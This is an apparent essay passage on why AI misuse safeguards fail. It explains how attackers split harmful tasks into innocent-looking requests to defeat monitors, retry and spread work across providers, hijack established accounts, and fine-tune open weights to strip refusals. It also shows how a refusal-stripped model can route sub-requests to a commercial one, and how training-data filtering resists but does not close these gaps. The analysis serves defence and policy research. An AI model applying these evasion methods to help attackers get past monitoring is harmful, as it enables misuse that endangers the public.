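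The monitor can still block some requests for a critical part, but it will also block innocent people who want the same thing. Suppose nine innocent users ask for the part that the attacker needs. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs, a monitor that blocks the attacker half of the time also blocks 4.5 innocent requests on average. For an attacker who tries once, Sun and colleagues show that the lowest achievable success rate is

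max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of innocent requests that the monitor blocks. D is the total, over all harmful tasks, of the innocent requests for the part of each task that the fewest innocent users request.

In one version of their data, 91 harmful tasks have 365 parts in total, and one innocent user asks for each part. Stopping every attack requires blocking 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25%. If the provider will block only 1% of innocent requests, B is 3.65 and the attacker succeeds about 96% of the time.

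The result depends on innocent users being as hard to recognise as the attacker. If innocent users keep the same accounts while the attacker has to open new ones, the monitor can use the age of an account to help tell them apart when the wording of a request does not. The provider can then refuse sensitive requests from new accounts with little effect on innocent users.

This advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a task has four parts and the best available way of asking for each gets through half of the time. One attempt per part succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With up to five attempts per part, the probability is

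(1 − 0.5⁵)⁴ ≈ 88%.

The attacker also learns from each attempt which requests get through. The provider learns much less, because it cannot tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an innocent user.

Sun and colleagues tested these conclusions on synthetic programming tasks in an isolated environment, using 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten policies, including one given the exact function each request would provide, either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

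These figures apply to attackers who have accounts that can't be linked to each other and tasks that split cleanly into useful parts. They don't measure how common such attackers are. Anthropic linked GTG-1002's accounts even though the group was well resourced.

### Identity checks, restricted access and several providers

Identity checks make new accounts harder to create and easier to link. They fail when the attacker takes over somebody else's account. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals who stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests appear to the provider to come from an established customer. Stricter checks also take some privacy from innocent users and exclude people who cannot prove who they are.

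A provider can instead reserve its most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers, which would protect against someone who needs those capabilities directly. This restriction would have done little in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where the strong model only had to write secure programs, which every programmer wants. Attackers also may not need the most capable models. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly limit harmful cyber work, but the attackers in its report achieved a great deal with the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

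None of these measures stops an attacker who spreads the work over several providers. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm once an account has collected four of the five parts of a harmful task. If the attacker divides the parts among three companies, none of them needs to supply more than two. Each company could check identities perfectly and link every account on its own service, and its monitor would still not raise an alarm.

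The proof by Sun and colleagues concerns a single service, but its limits should apply at least as strongly when requests are spread across companies. Their ideal monitor reads every request and lacks only the knowledge of which accounts are linked, whereas separate companies do not even read each other's requests. Anthropic acknowledges that it could observe only GTG-1002's use of Claude, which was enough because the group did so much of its work through one provider.

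Companies could pool their records, and Anthropic already shares some intelligence with partners. But companies usually exchange indicators of attacks that someone has already recognised. To recognise a split task in progress, they would have to compare harmless-looking requests from ordinary customers, which raises far greater privacy problems. No company has a record of what people ask models they run on their own computers.

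### Why further training undoes refusals

Anyone who has the weights of a model trained to refuse harmful requests can train it further on examples of compliance, which makes refusals less likely. This is usually much easier than teaching the model a new subject, because alignment training leaves most of its knowledge in place. The attacker in Wolf and colleagues' theorem about retained behaviour has to bring that behaviour back with a prompt every time, whereas an attacker with the weights can bring it back permanently.

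The altered model doesn't have to be very capable, because it can get help from a stronger one. Sun and colleagues gave their attacker a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusals removed, and kept only tasks that this model could not complete alone. It could still divide them into harmless-looking requests, send these to a commercial model and assemble the answers. The safety of a closed model therefore depends partly on which open models are available.

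After a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded when someone finds a new attack. Any safeguard in the weights has to withstand every method of altering them that anyone invents later, including methods that benefit from cheaper computing.

### Removing the knowledge instead

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it survives attempts to alter the weights. One way to achieve this is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has nothing dangerous to reveal even if someone removes its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

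The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. The team then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers apply after a model has learned the material, withstood less than a tenth as much.

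Those 300 million tokens are roughly the text of 2,000 books. Training a model of this size on them would take about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, less than a day's work for a modern AI chip. The protection therefore comes more from the difficulty of finding enough suitable text than from the price of computing. A lone attacker probably would not have that text, though a state laboratory might. The models withstood the attacks the team tried, but an attack that needs less text or computing might still exist.

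Filtering fails as a defence if someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. It removes facts but leaves the model's general ability to read, reason and explain, so the model can still use a technical document it has never encountered. The user can paste the document in or connect the model to a search tool. Another model could also supply the facts through answers that each look harmless.

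A developer who runs the model on its own servers can watch for such documents and control the search tool, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Filtering still makes misuse harder, because the attacker has to find and recognise the right material, which an untrained person may be unable to do.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is likely to work better in some fields than others. Few everyday tasks require detailed knowledge of biological weapons, so a model can do without it. Computer security is different, because a programmer has to understand a flaw to avoid it. A model that had never encountered security flaws would be less useful to attackers, but it would also write less secure programs.
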